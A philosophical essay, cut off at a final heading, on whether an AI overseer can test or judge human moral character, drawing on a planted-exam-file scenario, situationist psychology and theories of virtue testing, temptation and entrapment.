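# Whether an Artificial Agent Can Test or Judge Human Moral Character

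## The question and the assumptions behind it

Testing a person's moral character means arranging a situation to learn whether the person is good, and drawing a conclusion from what they do in it. Philosophers have discussed such tests for well over two thousand years, nearly always with a human tester in mind. The question here is whether the idea still makes sense when the tester is an artificial agent, meaning an AI system that perceives, chooses and acts, whether or not it has experiences or values of its own. An AI overseer is an artificial agent that also has the power to decide something about people based on its assessment of them.

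### The candidates and the file

Suppose a government owns a system so powerful that whoever controls it could do great harm, and has left an AI overseer to choose the controller. The four remaining candidates are all competent, but it is unclear whether they are honest enough for the post. On the evening before the final examination, each finds a file of model answers in a folder they have an ordinary reason to open. The overseer put the file there, though it looks like somebody's mistake, and records what each candidate does.

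Anna reads the answers and uses them the next day. Ben would like to, but he guesses that the system logs every access, so he doesn't open the file. Carla reports the leak. David sees what the file is, closes it and tells no one. The overseer rejects Anna as dishonest and continues to consider the other three. It gave them all an opportunity to cheat but never asked or encouraged them to, and this separates what philosophers call virtue testing from entrapment.

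Schemes like this long predate computers. In *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates choose the rulers of an ideal city by trial. The city's elders watch the young from childhood, give them tasks in which they are likely to forget their convictions or be deceived, and then expose them to terrors and then to pleasures, proving them "more thoroughly than gold is proved in the furnace". Those who pass as children, youths and adults will rule, and the city rejects the rest. The Chinese Text Project's *Lie Yu-kou*, a chapter of the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* in James Legge's translation, credits Confucius with nine tests, because people's feelings "lie deep" and their manner misleads. One is to entrust a man with wealth and see whether he is benevolent, and another is to get him drunk. Both schemes draw on far more than one evening's conduct, yet Socrates still disclaims any "pretension to exactness".

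A modern counterpart is *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), which argues that rulers with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's worst catastrophes, and that such people could do even more damage with advanced AI. Althaus and Baumann want "manipulation-proof" measures of these traits, because a clever and malevolent person can lie in interviews and questionnaires. The measures would be used to screen heads of government, chief executives and the people whose feedback might one day steer a powerful AI system. A measure that worked could serve as what they call an "objective arbiter of good intentions" and be used in hiring much as security clearances are. They acknowledge that a government could brand its opponents as psychopaths, and that any imperfect test will condemn some harmless people and clear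 some dangerous ones. Their proposal is more modest than the overseer's task because it aims only to identify the worst people, not to find out who is good, and it leaves the decision to human institutions.

### Acts, character and predictions

When the overseer calls Anna dishonest, it is judging her moral character as well as saying that she cheated. Moral character is a person's lasting dispositions to think, feel and act well or badly. A person can have a disposition without always showing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*, by the philosopher Kevin Timpe, gives the example of a sugar cube, which is soluble even if nobody ever drops it in water. On the traditional view that Timpe describes, which draws on Aristotle, these dispositions change only slowly and show themselves in many kinds of situation. They also allow exceptions, so someone who tells a single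 lie may still have an honest character. People are responsible for these dispositions, whereas a settled preference for coffee over tea is also lasting but earns nobody praise or resentment.

Values are what a person cares about, as opposed to what they reliably do. Ben behaved as well as David that evening, but he cared about winning, and only the fear of being caught held him back. In a much harsher example from Timpe, a man called Chester wants to molest children and would do so if he thought he could get away with it, but he never does because there is a police station across the street from the playground. Timpe holds that Chester deserves blame for the kind of person he is, even though he has done nothing that deserves punishment. If so, a person with a very bad character can have a spotless record.

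The overseer also needs a standard of good conduct or good character for marking the test. David, for example, did not cheat, but he kept quiet about a leak that gave other candidates an unfair chance. The overseer passed him, but under a stricter standard his silence would have counted against him on the same evidence.

An examiner could ask three different questions about Anna. The first is whether it was wrong of her to use the answers, which depends on the rules, what happened that evening and any excuse she may have. The second is whether she is a dishonest person, which depends on how she has behaved on many other occasions. The third, which is probably the government's concern, is whether she will misuse the controls. Answering it requires a forecast, and a forecaster may use anything that correlates with misuse, including facts of no moral interest, such as a candidate's age.

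These questions are easy to confuse because their answers often agree. On the traditional view, character traits should predict fairly well what someone will do. But the answers can also differ. A forecast that Chester will harm no one is correct as long as the police station stays open, but it doesn't describe his character. Judgements of acts and of persons also differ, as Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) found in a series of psychological studies. They concluded that executive perks that cost a company relatively little can provoke public outrage because people react strongly to a nearly harmless act when they think it reveals a lot about the character of whoever did it. The overseer's test is similar, since looking at some model answers does little damage in itself and matters mainly for what it may reveal.

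Philosophers disagree about which of these judgements comes first. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that people apply the words "virtue" and "vice" both to standing traits and to single desires and actions. Aristotle put the traits first, since he thought an act is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous disposition. On his view, the overseer could not call Carla's report an honest act in the full sense until it knew that Carla was an honest person. Other philosophers start with the individual desire or action, so they can call the report virtuous whatever Carla is usually like.

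### Three ways the project could fail

The project might be incoherent because one of its concepts does not apply, in which case better methods would not help. It might be unworkable because the evidence cannot support a verdict, even though character is real and the standard is clear. Or it might be illegitimate because the tester has no right to carry it out. Someone who reads a stranger's diary without permission may learn the truth about the stranger, but that does not justify reading it.

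*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws a distinction close to the one between the incoherent and the unworkable. It reviews 283 reported failures of deployed AI from 2012 to 2021 and identifies a class of impossible tasks, which no system could perform however well it was built. Some of these are conceptually impossible. The main example is software said to detect "criminality" from a person's face, which researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that theirs could do. There is no plausible link between a person's face and criminality. Other tasks are practically impossible, and the paper places many predictive policing tools in this group. Crime has a fairly fixed definition, but forecasting it requires accurate records of when and where crimes happen. Such records do not exist, because victims report unevenly and police find more crime where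 they look for it.

The match is not exact, because "incoherent" is the narrower word. A task with no link between data and target is hopeless, but its concepts may still make sense. Practical impossibility carries over more directly. Raji and colleagues point out that it can depend on circumstances, so a task may be impossible for one group of developers but possible for another with better data. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted their classification and mentioned, as a possible further case, tasks that need information that does not exist in any form a computer can process. A more intelligent machine would not remove that obstacle. Ben's reason for leaving the file shut may be information of this kind, if he never wrote it down or told anyone.

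Whether a tool is legitimate is a separate question from whether it works. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) starts from validity, the social scientists' term for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, but its questions for developers also cover whether the predictive task is legitimate. The distinction matters because more tests and better data might rescue an unworkable project but would not help an illegitimate one, which needs the consent of the people it affects, a different tester, or a decision not to proceed.

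### The five premises

For the overseer's verdict on Anna to be what it appears to be, five things have to be true.

1. People have a character that can be tested.
2. Conduct in a designed test reveals it.
3. The machine knows the right standard.
4. The machine's output is a judgement and not only a measurement.
5. The machine may test and judge people.

The first premise is that the candidates differ from one another in lasting, morally important ways that extend beyond one narrow setting. This premise would matter just as much if the tester were human. Anna's conduct with an examination file has to reflect the same trait as her conduct with a dangerous machine. Philosophers call a trait this broad a global trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives a definition by the philosopher John Doris, who doubts that most people have many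 such traits. By his definition, a person with a global trait shows it reliably when similar situations recur, and also across situations that differ widely in how easy they make it to act well. For example, a temperate person eats moderately in restaurants year after year, and is also moderate at home, at airports and with drink.

The second premise is that what candidates do in a situation the overseer has arranged is good evidence of what they are like when nobody has arranged anything. This requires conduct to reveal enough of a person's values to tell Ben from David, neither of whom used the answers. An overseer could run dozens of tests, and no single one has to settle the matter.

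The third premise is that a right standard exists and that the machine has it in a form it can apply to particular people, including hard cases like David. A general rule against cheating would not be enough. The machine would have to know whether silence about a leak is a fault, how serious a fault it is, what would excuse it, and which differences between situations matter. Rachana Kamtekar defends Aristotle's approach in an argument summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She holds that a virtuous person is consistent relative to their own values, goals and plans. If so, conduct that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to the person.

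The fourth premise depends on the difference between detection and judgement. Detecting means sorting people by some property, while judging also means holding them answerable for it. Raji and colleagues recount a British case in which software compared voices and officials turned its output into an accusation of cheating. After a television programme exposed cheating in the English language tests that foreign students took, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid", or about 34,000, and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, could not check these results itself, but it began to cancel the visas of people whose tests ETS had marked invalid. Estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions,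 3,600 won. The fourth premise gives both detection and judgement to the machine, so when the overseer calls Anna dishonest it is blaming her, in whatever sense a machine can blame. It may then also need what philosophers call standing, an entitlement to blame that is separate from whether she deserves it.

The last premise is that the overseer is allowed both to deceive the candidates with a planted file and to decide their future based on the result. A government might grant one of these permissions without the other. The four candidates applied for the post but did not agree to the planted file.

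The project would be incoherent if people had no character, if nothing a machine produced could count as a judgement, or if there were no single right standard for judging character. It would be unworkable if conduct in tests revealed too little about character, or if the machine had not learned the right standard. It would be illegitimate if the machine had no permission, even if its verdict on Anna were true.

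A less ambitious project could drop some of these assumptions. A government that only wanted to know who was likely to misuse the controls would not need the machine to judge anyone. It might not even need a theory of character if it had a reliable statistical predictor. It would still need a definition of misuse and the right to collect the evidence.

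## Whether people have a character that can be tested

A global trait of dishonesty would link Anna's conduct with the examination file to her conduct with the dangerous machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Doris defines such a trait as stable over time and consistent across different situations. If Anna cheats in every examination she sits, her dishonesty is stable. It is consistent only if she also pads her expenses, lies to her friends and hides faults in equipment she looks after. The overseer needs consistency to infer from Anna's conduct with the examination file how she would act with the machine, because the two situations differ.

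Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, argue that most people have no virtues or vices of this kind. Their position, situationism, takes its name from a movement in the psychology of the 1960s and 1970s. Situationists hold that conduct depends more on the situation, and less on the person, than we usually assume. Doris opens *Lack of Character* (2002) by claiming that behaviour is "extraordinarily sensitive to variation in circumstance".

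### The argument from the experiments

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If most people had virtues or vices that were global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving accordingly across many different situations.
2. Experiments do not show this.
3. So most people do not have such virtues or vices.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the experiments were suitable and what they showed. The conclusion also leaves room for some traits. In *As a Matter of Fact*, Doris and Stich (2012) reject the slogan that traits "do not exist", because hardly anyone denies that people differ in lasting ways. Doris allows that a few people may be truly virtuous or vicious. He also accepts local traits, which operate only in a narrow type of situation, so Anna may well have a settled habit of cheating in examinations.

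Harman goes further in the abstract of a 1999 paper, listed on PhilArchive. He accuses ordinary moral thought of the "fundamental attribution error", which is to explain what people do by their traits and overlook the situation. Clarke replies, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, that an error seen in laboratories may not be widespread in everyday judgements of other people. Even if Clarke is right, his reply removes only one reason to distrust those judgements and leaves the experiments on conduct unanswered.

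Nearly all of the experiments that Harman and Doris discuss are about compassion, because psychologists have studied helping far more than other moral conduct. One of the best known, published by Isen and Levin in 1972, is also one of the shakiest. They arranged for some people to find a dime in the coin return slot of a phone booth. Each person then had a chance to help a woman who had dropped some papers. 88% of those who found a dime helped, compared with 4% of those who did not. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to repeat a follow-up study. In that attempt, people who found a dime posted an apparently lost letter no more often than people who didn't. This did not directly test the result with the dropped papers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many other studies of mood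 and helping found a pattern similar to Isen and Levin's. It seems reasonable to believe that a good mood makes people more helpful, but to doubt that finding a dime has as large an effect as Isen and Levin reported.

Other trivial circumstances seem to matter. Doris and Stich cite an experiment in which 80% of people helped an apparently injured man who had dropped some books, but only 15% did when a lawnmower was running nearby. In another, 63% of passers-by with time to spare helped someone in apparent distress, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

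In Latané and Rodin's 1969 "Lady in Distress" experiment, participants heard a staged accident in the next room, in which a bookshelf seemed to fall on a woman, who screamed and cried out in pain. Of the participants who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those who shared the room with a stranger who did nothing. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver attribute such results to fear of embarrassment, which people underestimate. On their account, the cause lies partly in the person, so the experiment does not show that people lack lasting dispositions, although a disposition to leave an injured person without help for fear of embarrassment is not a virtue.

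How people behave in a laboratory with one unhelpful stranger may be a poor guide to how they behave on a city street. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in, for example by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or consoling the victim. Each additional bystander raised by about 10% the odds that somebody would help.

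This is good news for victims, but it reveals less about individuals than it seems to. The average incident had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened. If each of 16 people had only the 7% chance of helping found in the "Lady in Distress" experiment, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. A 14% chance for each person would bring it up to 90.9%. Real bystanders influence one another, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that victims can nearly always get help even where most people do nothing. An overseer choosing among four individuals needs to know how each one is likely to act, and Philpot and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the presence of others makes a given person less likely to act.

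Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran between 1960 and 1963, are harder to dismiss. *The Indeterminacy Paradox* (Vranas, 2004) describes the set-up. A participant comes to a laboratory at Yale for what he believes is a study of memory, and meets a second volunteer, who is Milgram's accomplice. The accomplice mentions a slight heart condition, then sits strapped into a chair in the next room. Each time the accomplice gives a wrong answer, the participant has to give him a shock, moving up a panel of 30 switches that runs from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks are fake, but a tape plays protests, demands for release and screams, and after 330 volts the accomplice falls silent. If the participant objects, the experimenter tells him up to four times to carry on.

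In the version known as experiment five, 80% of participants continued to at least 270 volts and 65% continued to 450. In another version, two authority figures gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped there or one switch later.

Harman and Doris argue that people responded strongly to things of no moral importance, such as a coin or a passive stranger, and too weakly to a man's screams. A compassionate person would not respond this way. Their case does not rest on bad behaviour alone, since most people behaved well in some of these conditions.

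Some philosophers reply that the participants did have compassion but another virtue outweighed it. Milgram's participants may have been exercising obedience, and those who ignored the crash may have been trusting the stranger's judgement. Vranas considers a version of this reply and argues that trust in the experimenter might explain why people went on but would not justify it. The screams should have made them question whether the experimenter was a competent moral guide, and a substantial minority did refuse. It is also hard to think of a virtue that would stop people from helping to pick up papers only when they had not found a dime. If the reply were right, the overseer would have a harder task, because it would need to work out which of several virtues lay behind each act.

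### Rare virtue and practical wisdom

Many defenders of Aristotle accept the experimental results but deny that they are a problem. Plato and Aristotle both thought virtue was rare, and DePaul says the results are pretty much what Plato would have predicted. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid what is base, as Ben did when he left the file shut, because of the penalties and not because it is disgraceful.

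If virtue is rare, virtue ethics can still serve as an account of what people should aim at. A scheme like Plato's can still work too, because it needs only a handful of rulers, who can be sought across a whole city. But the overseer has only four candidates and may find that none of them has the virtue it is looking for. The rarity of virtue doesn't justify calling Anna dishonest either, because situationists also deny that most people have global vices. Bates and Kleingeld (2018) argue instead that vices are common.

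Rachana Kamtekar objects to the idea of character behind the first premise. For Aristotle, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to one's situation in judgement and feeling as well as in action. It also requires practical wisdom, a disposition to deliberate well about what makes for a good life. An experimenter who records only whether someone picked up some papers therefore misses most of what matters. A wise person may tell a colleague the truth but lie to a murderer about where a friend is, and a count of lies would make that person look inconsistent.

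This is a good reason not to judge character from a list of acts, but it does not fully answer the situationists, who can say that a wise person would not give much weight to a dime or a lawnmower. It also makes testing hard, because the tester would have to understand what each candidate was trying to do. Carla may have reported the leak out of fairness or to get a rival into trouble, and the report would look the same in the overseer's records.

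### Profiles and mixed traits

People's behavior can vary a lot and may still follow a pattern. The psychologist Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book made him the best-known situationist in psychology, later complained that readers had taken it to mean that people don't behave consistently at all. He and his colleagues went on to study children at a summer treatment camp, comparing how aggressive each child was when another child teased them, when another child approached them and when an adult warned them. Most children behaved differently from one situation to the next, but the situations that provoked aggression varied from child to child, so teasing might make one child lash out but not another.

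Mischel and Yuichi Shoda describe such a pattern as a set of "if this situation, then that conduct" statements, and they argue that the pattern can stay the same while the conduct changes. The pattern an observer finds depends on how they sort the situations. An observer sees an office and a bowling alley as different places, but someone who feels criticised in both may become equally defensive in both. Psychologists call the features an observer would list "nominal" and the features that carry meaning for the person "psychologically salient".

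The philosopher Christian Miller uses this distinction in his theory. He thinks most people do have global traits, but ones that are neither virtues nor vices, which he calls mixed traits. A person with a mixed helping trait might help when feeling guilty, cheerful or briefly sorry for someone, and hold back when afraid of embarrassment. These dispositions last, apply in many settings and vary between people. They lead to good conduct in some situations and bad conduct in others.

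In *The Philosophy and Psychology of Character*, Miller (2021) treats virtue as a matter of degree with a minimum, so a person who falls below the minimum for honesty does not have that virtue. One of his conditions is that an honest person who freely takes part in something with fair rules will regularly refrain from cheating, even when cheating is sure to bring some benefit. This condition seems to fit Anna's examination, but a single evening can neither establish nor rule out that someone regularly refrains from cheating.

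Miller's theory implies that most of our everyday attributions of virtue and vice are false. Westra sets out this implication in *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* in order to argue against it. Suppose you call a friend generous because she often gives to charity. According to Miller, she probably has a mixed giving trait, meaning that she sometimes gives for good reasons, sometimes gives for dubious ones, and sometimes gives nothing when she should. Words like "generous" and "cruel" fit a few people, such as Gandhi and Hitler, but we misapply them to nearly everyone else because ordinary language has no words for mixed traits and because we jump to conclusions from single acts. On this theory, the overseer would probably be wrong to call Anna dishonest or Carla honest.

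In *Character and Moral Psychology*, a review of Miller's book of the same name, Doris and Spino doubt that mixed traits tell us much. If helping depends on a particular blend of guilt, embarrassment, anger and belief, that blend may rarely recur, and the supposedly global trait looks much like the situation-bound behaviour that situationists described. Mixed traits also make it hard for anyone to act out of character. Suppose Sara helps people only when she is in a good mood, but then starts a new job and helps her colleagues whatever her mood because she wants friends. A believer in mixed traits can add this to the description of her trait.

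Doris and Spino's best example is Greg, who is honest on every second occasion because each honest act exhausts him. His conduct is regular, but nobody would call him honest. Doris and Spino accept that a complicated theory may be true, and Miller is not trying to defend the ordinary concept of honesty. An overseer could still use a profile like Greg's if it wrote the profile down in advance and the profile then predicted what he did next, but a pattern fitted to his conduct afterwards would be worthless.

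### Westra's defence of ordinary judgement

Westra argues that if Miller were right that most people have mixed traits, people would disagree about one another's character much more than they do. He compares Miller's theory to an imaginary epidemic, which he calls Outbreak. Doctors know of two rare viruses, one that causes symptoms A and B and another that causes C and D. Most patients have a third, unidentified virus that sometimes causes B and sometimes C. Doctors who see B diagnose the first virus and doctors who see C diagnose the second, so a patient who visits several doctors is likely to get contradictory diagnoses. Similarly, if acquaintances have only words like "kind" and "cruel" to describe people with mixed traits, they should contradict one another.

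To measure how far people agree about someone's personality, psychologists have asked several people to fill in a questionnaire about the same person and calculated how closely their ratings correlate, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The table gives the figures that Westra reports, including some from Connelly and Ones (2010), a large review of earlier studies.

| What people rated | Between different observers | Between observers and the person |
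| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness (Connelly and Ones) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Conscientiousness (Connelly and Ones) | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Honesty-humility, well-acquainted students | not given | 0.52 to 0.54 |
| Honesty-humility, more diverse groups | not given | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Relative strength of a person's virtues (Helzer and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Agreeableness and conscientiousness are only rough stand-ins for moral character, since some of the questions used to measure them concern popularity or good manners. Honesty-humility, a trait in the six-part HEXACO model of personality, is a closer match. It covers being fair and genuine with others even when one could exploit them without retaliation. One question is whether the respondent would be tempted to use counterfeit money if sure of getting away with it. People who describe themselves as high in honesty-humility behave unethically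 less often in many contexts.

The last row of the table concerns profiles, meaning how strong a person's virtues are relative to each other. Two of Gina's friends may disagree about how temperate she is but agree that she is more loyal than compassionate and more compassionate than temperate. Helzer and colleagues (2014) found strong agreement about profiles and weaker agreement about single virtues (0.15 to 0.42).

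Westra argues that shared stereotypes, such as that women are kind and men are brave, cannot fully explain why the observers agree. Observers agree more closely the better they know the person, which a shared stereotype would not explain. Their ratings also predict conduct. For example, people whom others rate high in honesty-humility divide money more fairly in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other has no say.

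This is strong evidence that people differ in real and lasting ways, and that those who know them can tell. It is weaker evidence against Miller. A correlation measures whether observers rank people in roughly the same order, which would stay the same if everyone were much less honest. So observers could agree about who is more honest even if nobody reached Miller's minimum. The prediction of widespread disagreement is also less secure than Outbreak suggests. Miller holds that mixed traits vary between individuals, and some people's may produce good conduct much more often than others'. Friends could notice the difference and agree about it.

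Westra gives a further argument that ordinary people are right to call their friends compassionate. The experiments that Miller relies on test whether people help strangers, but most of us judge compassion by how someone treats family, friends, neighbours and colleagues, because that is the treatment we see and are affected by. Westra cites research showing that people devote about 40% of their social time to their five closest friends and relatives, and another 20% to the next ten. Someone who reliably helps these fifteen people may count as compassionate by the ordinary standard, even if they ignore a stranger's dropped papers. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Miller's earlier book gives a similar example of a woman named Maria, who runs a shelter because the plight of homeless people broke her heart. The reviewer would call her compassionate even if she did no small favours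 for random strangers.

Honesty seems to work the same way. In diary studies, people told most of their minor lies to casual acquaintances and found it more distressing to lie to those close to them. There is less evidence for compassion. Westra predicts that people help those they know far more often than they help strangers in experiments, but acknowledges that confirming this will require measuring everyday conduct.

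A follower of Kant might object that compassion which stops at one's own circle is not a virtue. Westra answers that this objection faults ordinary people for having too low a standard, whereas Miller faults them for applying their standard badly. This answer works against Miller but helps the overseer little. Whoever controls the dangerous machine will have power over millions of strangers, and Westra concedes that ordinary judgement is probably less reliable about how far a person's compassion extends beyond their own circle, so glowing references from David's friends would not establish how he would treat strangers.

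### What is left for a tester to find

If a candidate is one of the few with a global virtue or vice, almost any well-designed situation will reveal something about how they would behave at the controls. If Mischel or Miller is right, the overseer should look for a profile instead. It might find that David follows rules that apply to him but keeps quiet about other people's failings. That would matter in the new post if he saw a colleague's mistake with the machine as the same kind of problem as somebody else's leaked file. If most people have only local traits, Anna's cheating shows how she behaves in examinations, and the overseer would need a test that closely resembled the job.

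These findings do not yet show whether a candidate is a good person, and Vranas argues that for most people the question has no answer. Besides Milgram's work, he draws on experiments in which most people behaved admirably. In one, a woman on a beach asked a stranger to watch her things, and a few minutes later an apparent thief walked off with her radio. All ten people who were asked ran after him and stopped him. Vranas concludes that most people are "fragmented", meaning that they would behave deplorably in a great many varied situations and admirably in a great many others. He thinks that a fragmented person is not good, bad or in between, just as a lake with many hot and many cold areas has no overall temperature, not even a mild one.

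He also offers a proof, which assumes that if one person would behave much better than another in many situations and much worse in many others, neither is the better person overall. He compares Frances, a fragmented person, with two imagined people. The first is a bad person who behaves deplorably wherever Frances behaves admirably, and neutrally everywhere else. Each behaves much better than the other in many situations, so Frances is not the better person. But anyone good or intermediate is better than every bad person, so Frances is neither good nor intermediate. The second is a good person who behaves admirably wherever Frances behaves deplorably, and neutrally everywhere else. By the same reasoning, this person is not better than Frances. But every good person is better than every bad one, so Frances is not bad either.

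The assumption is the weak point, because someone who thinks that character works like a grade average would say that Frances is better than the bad person in the example. Her conduct is admirable where his is deplorable, while his is only neutral where hers is deplorable, so she outdoes him by more than he outdoes her. On this view, "Is Frances good?" always has an answer, but the answer depends on how many kindnesses make up for a cruelty and on which situations go into the average. Conduct alone cannot settle either question, so two testers with the same complete record could reach opposite verdicts.

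The question "What would this person do here?" avoids the difficulty because it concerns only one situation, so there is nothing to weigh up. In *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, Vranas (2009) recommends replacing verdicts on whole people with evaluations of how they behave in a restricted range of situations. Such questions are often easy to answer. Vranas points out that people tend to act in much the same way when a situation recurs, which is why we can predict what our friends will do. Our predictions often fail in unusual situations, and Hartshorne and May's studies of schoolchildren in the 1920s found only weak links between dishonesty in one setting and in another. Taking charge of a machine of unprecedented power would be an unusual situation for all four candidates. There may well be a fact about what each of them would do with it, but their friends have never had a chance to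 see them in that situation.

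## What a test of virtue is

Nobody has seen the four candidates in charge of a dangerous machine, so the overseer has to create a situation it can observe, and it plants the file as a virtue test. Virtue testing means intentionally giving someone an opportunity to do what the tester considers wrong, to discover or show whether they are disposed to do it.

The tester has to provide the opportunity on purpose. If a clerk had left the model answers in the folder by mistake, Anna could still have cheated and the overseer could have learned just as much, but nobody would have tested her. The tester also needs the right purpose. People who lend a neighbour their house keys knowingly give the neighbour a chance to steal, but most only want their plants watered. Latané and Rodin gave people an opportunity to ignore a woman who seemed to be hurt, but they wanted to know how the presence of a stranger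 affects helping, not whether a particular participant was callous. An overseer could use the same staged accident as a virtue test.

The tester must believe the act is wrong, but the belief need not be true. An overseer that valued loyalty above everything and disapproved of people who report leaks could plant the same file, and Carla would fail its test. Conversely, a gang might leave a wallet in the street to find a recruit who is willing to steal. If the gang members see nothing wrong with stealing, they are not testing virtue in this sense, although they learn as much about the passers-by as a police officer would with the same wallet.

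Testers sometimes believe they already know the answer. Suppose two people disagree about whether their colleague Kim is a thief. One is sure that Kim is honest and suggests leaving some money out, expecting that Kim will not take it or even want to. This is still a virtue test, because its purpose is to show the other colleague what Kim is like.

### Testing, tempting and entrapping

Kim's defender hopes that Kim will feel no urge to steal, whereas a tempter wants the target to feel one. To be tempted is to feel an urge to do something and some conflict about doing it. Intentional temptation means offering the opportunity in order to produce that urge. For example, a police officer who wants to catch muggers might dress as a frail old man, totter along the street, drop some cash and ask a stranger the way to the bank. He never suggests a robbery, but he wants the stranger to notice how easy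 it would be.

Entrapment requires the tester to procure the act, which means getting the target to do it by asking, persuading or inciting. A heavy hint, a bribe or a threat can be enough, but secretly drugging someone is not, because procurement has to work through what the tester communicates to the target. The tester must also intend that someone will be able to prosecute or expose the target for the act. An undercover officer who asks a suspected dealer for drugs, buys them and makes an arrest has entrapped the dealer, but an officer who waits in disguise until the dealer makes an offer has not. Leaving a wallet in the street is not entrapment either, even if the person who left it hoped that somebody would take it.

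A single scheme can be all three. The officer who asks for drugs may want to learn whether the dealer is disposed to sell them, and may also wave banknotes to make the sale more attractive. The target often cannot tell a test from a temptation, because the difference lies in the tester's intention. Anna would have found the same file whether the overseer wanted her to feel an urge to cheat or hoped that she wouldn't.

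Milgram's obedience experiments did more than offer an opportunity, since the experimenter told reluctant participants to carry on. They were not entrapment in the full sense, because Milgram was not trying to prosecute or expose anyone. But a participant who continued to 450 volts could fairly protest, "You told me to," which Anna cannot say to the overseer. This protest is one reason entrapment is harder to justify than the other two.

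### Whether a machine can be the tester

An artificial agent can meet most of the definition without special difficulty. If it chooses its actions for their expected results, it can put a file in a folder because it expects different candidates to react differently, and in the sense that matters here, it does so intentionally. It can make the file look misplaced, record who opens it and revise its estimate of each candidate. It would need to predict what will produce an urge in order to tempt someone, while entrapment would require it to ask or persuade the person and to plan to expose them afterwards.

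The harder condition is that the tester must consider the act wrong. A ticket barrier separates people who have paid from people who haven't, but nobody thinks it disapproves of fare dodging. Unlike the barrier, the overseer might explain why using leaked answers is unfair, recognise unfamiliar forms of cheating and take account of excuses. Whether this amounts to considering cheating wrong depends on whether the overseer needs values of its own to do so.

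The difficulty does not arise if the machine only carries out a person's test. Suppose the government's head of security decides to plant the file, chooses what will count as failing, and has a program put the file in place. The head of security is then the tester, and the program is equipment, like a hidden camera.

People can also delegate part of the work. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a set of questions from an existing research project but wrote its own follow-up questions based on people's answers. The interviews show how a machine can have some freedom within an inquiry whose purpose people have set, though they were not tests of virtue.

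The overseer has more freedom than that interviewer, because the government asked it to find out who was honest enough and left it to decide what would count as dishonesty. If the overseer doesn't consider anything wrong, the arrangement is a virtue test only if the government itself considers the conduct in question wrong. Anna's case probably meets this condition, since the government presumably thinks that cheating in its examinations is wrong. David's may not, because the government may never have considered whether a candidate should report a leak. The overseer would then have found out that David kept quiet, without anyone having tested his virtue in that respect.

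### What tests are for

Several books of the Bible compare the testing of people to a metalsmith's work. Gaffney points out in *Experimenting on Morality* that the smith's fire both assays the ore, showing how much precious metal it contains, and refines it by separating the metal from the impurities. A test can likewise reveal something about a person or make that person better.

Plato's trials of future rulers are mainly an assay, which the elders use to find out who will hold on to the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. In Paul Shorey's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Socrates describes three ways in which people lose a true belief against their will. He calls it theft when they forget the belief over time or are argued out of it, force when pain or suffering changes their minds, and sorcery when pleasure or fear does.

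Plato has a trial for each. The deceptive tasks show who is open to theft, and the terrors and pleasures show who is open to sorcery, much as trainers lead colts towards noise to see whether they shy. The elders also put the young through toils, pains and competitions to find out who gives way to suffering. If the elders want the young to feel drawn to the pleasures, they are tempting them as well as testing them. The overseer's file is a much narrower test because it only offers an advantage, so it would not reveal a candidate who resists advantages but gives way under pain or to a clever argument.

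Other tests are meant to convince a third party. In the Book of Job, Satan suggests that Job is devout only because God has made him prosperous. God lets Satan take away Job's wealth, children and health to test whether Job will then curse God. God already thinks highly of Job, so only Satan needs convincing. Similarly, a police chief might test officers he trusts if the public suspected them of corruption and unrest was likely. He could leave money lying around the station to show that nobody would take it.

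Gaffney thinks Job's opening chapters bring in Satan because the writer was reluctant to make God the tempter. Satan designs and carries out the ordeal, but he needs God's permission, so in Gaffney's view God remains responsible. A government that authorised an overseer to test people would be responsible in much the same way.

A test can also inform the person who takes it. In Ecclesiastes, God tests people to show them that they are only animals. Gaffney finds that in Ecclesiasticus, a later book of Jewish wisdom, the purpose shifts from testing people to improving them. Trials become hard lessons that inform human beings rather than God.

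These purposes require different test designs. A test that must convince a third party needs evidence that party can inspect. A test meant to teach Anna about herself requires the overseer to tell her about it afterwards. Training is hard to combine with measurement because it is meant to change the disposition the tester is measuring. If the overseer told Anna that it had caught her, she might become more honest, or she might learn to check for access logs as Ben did. A second test would then not show what she was like before the first.

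### Why test someone whose conduct you already know?

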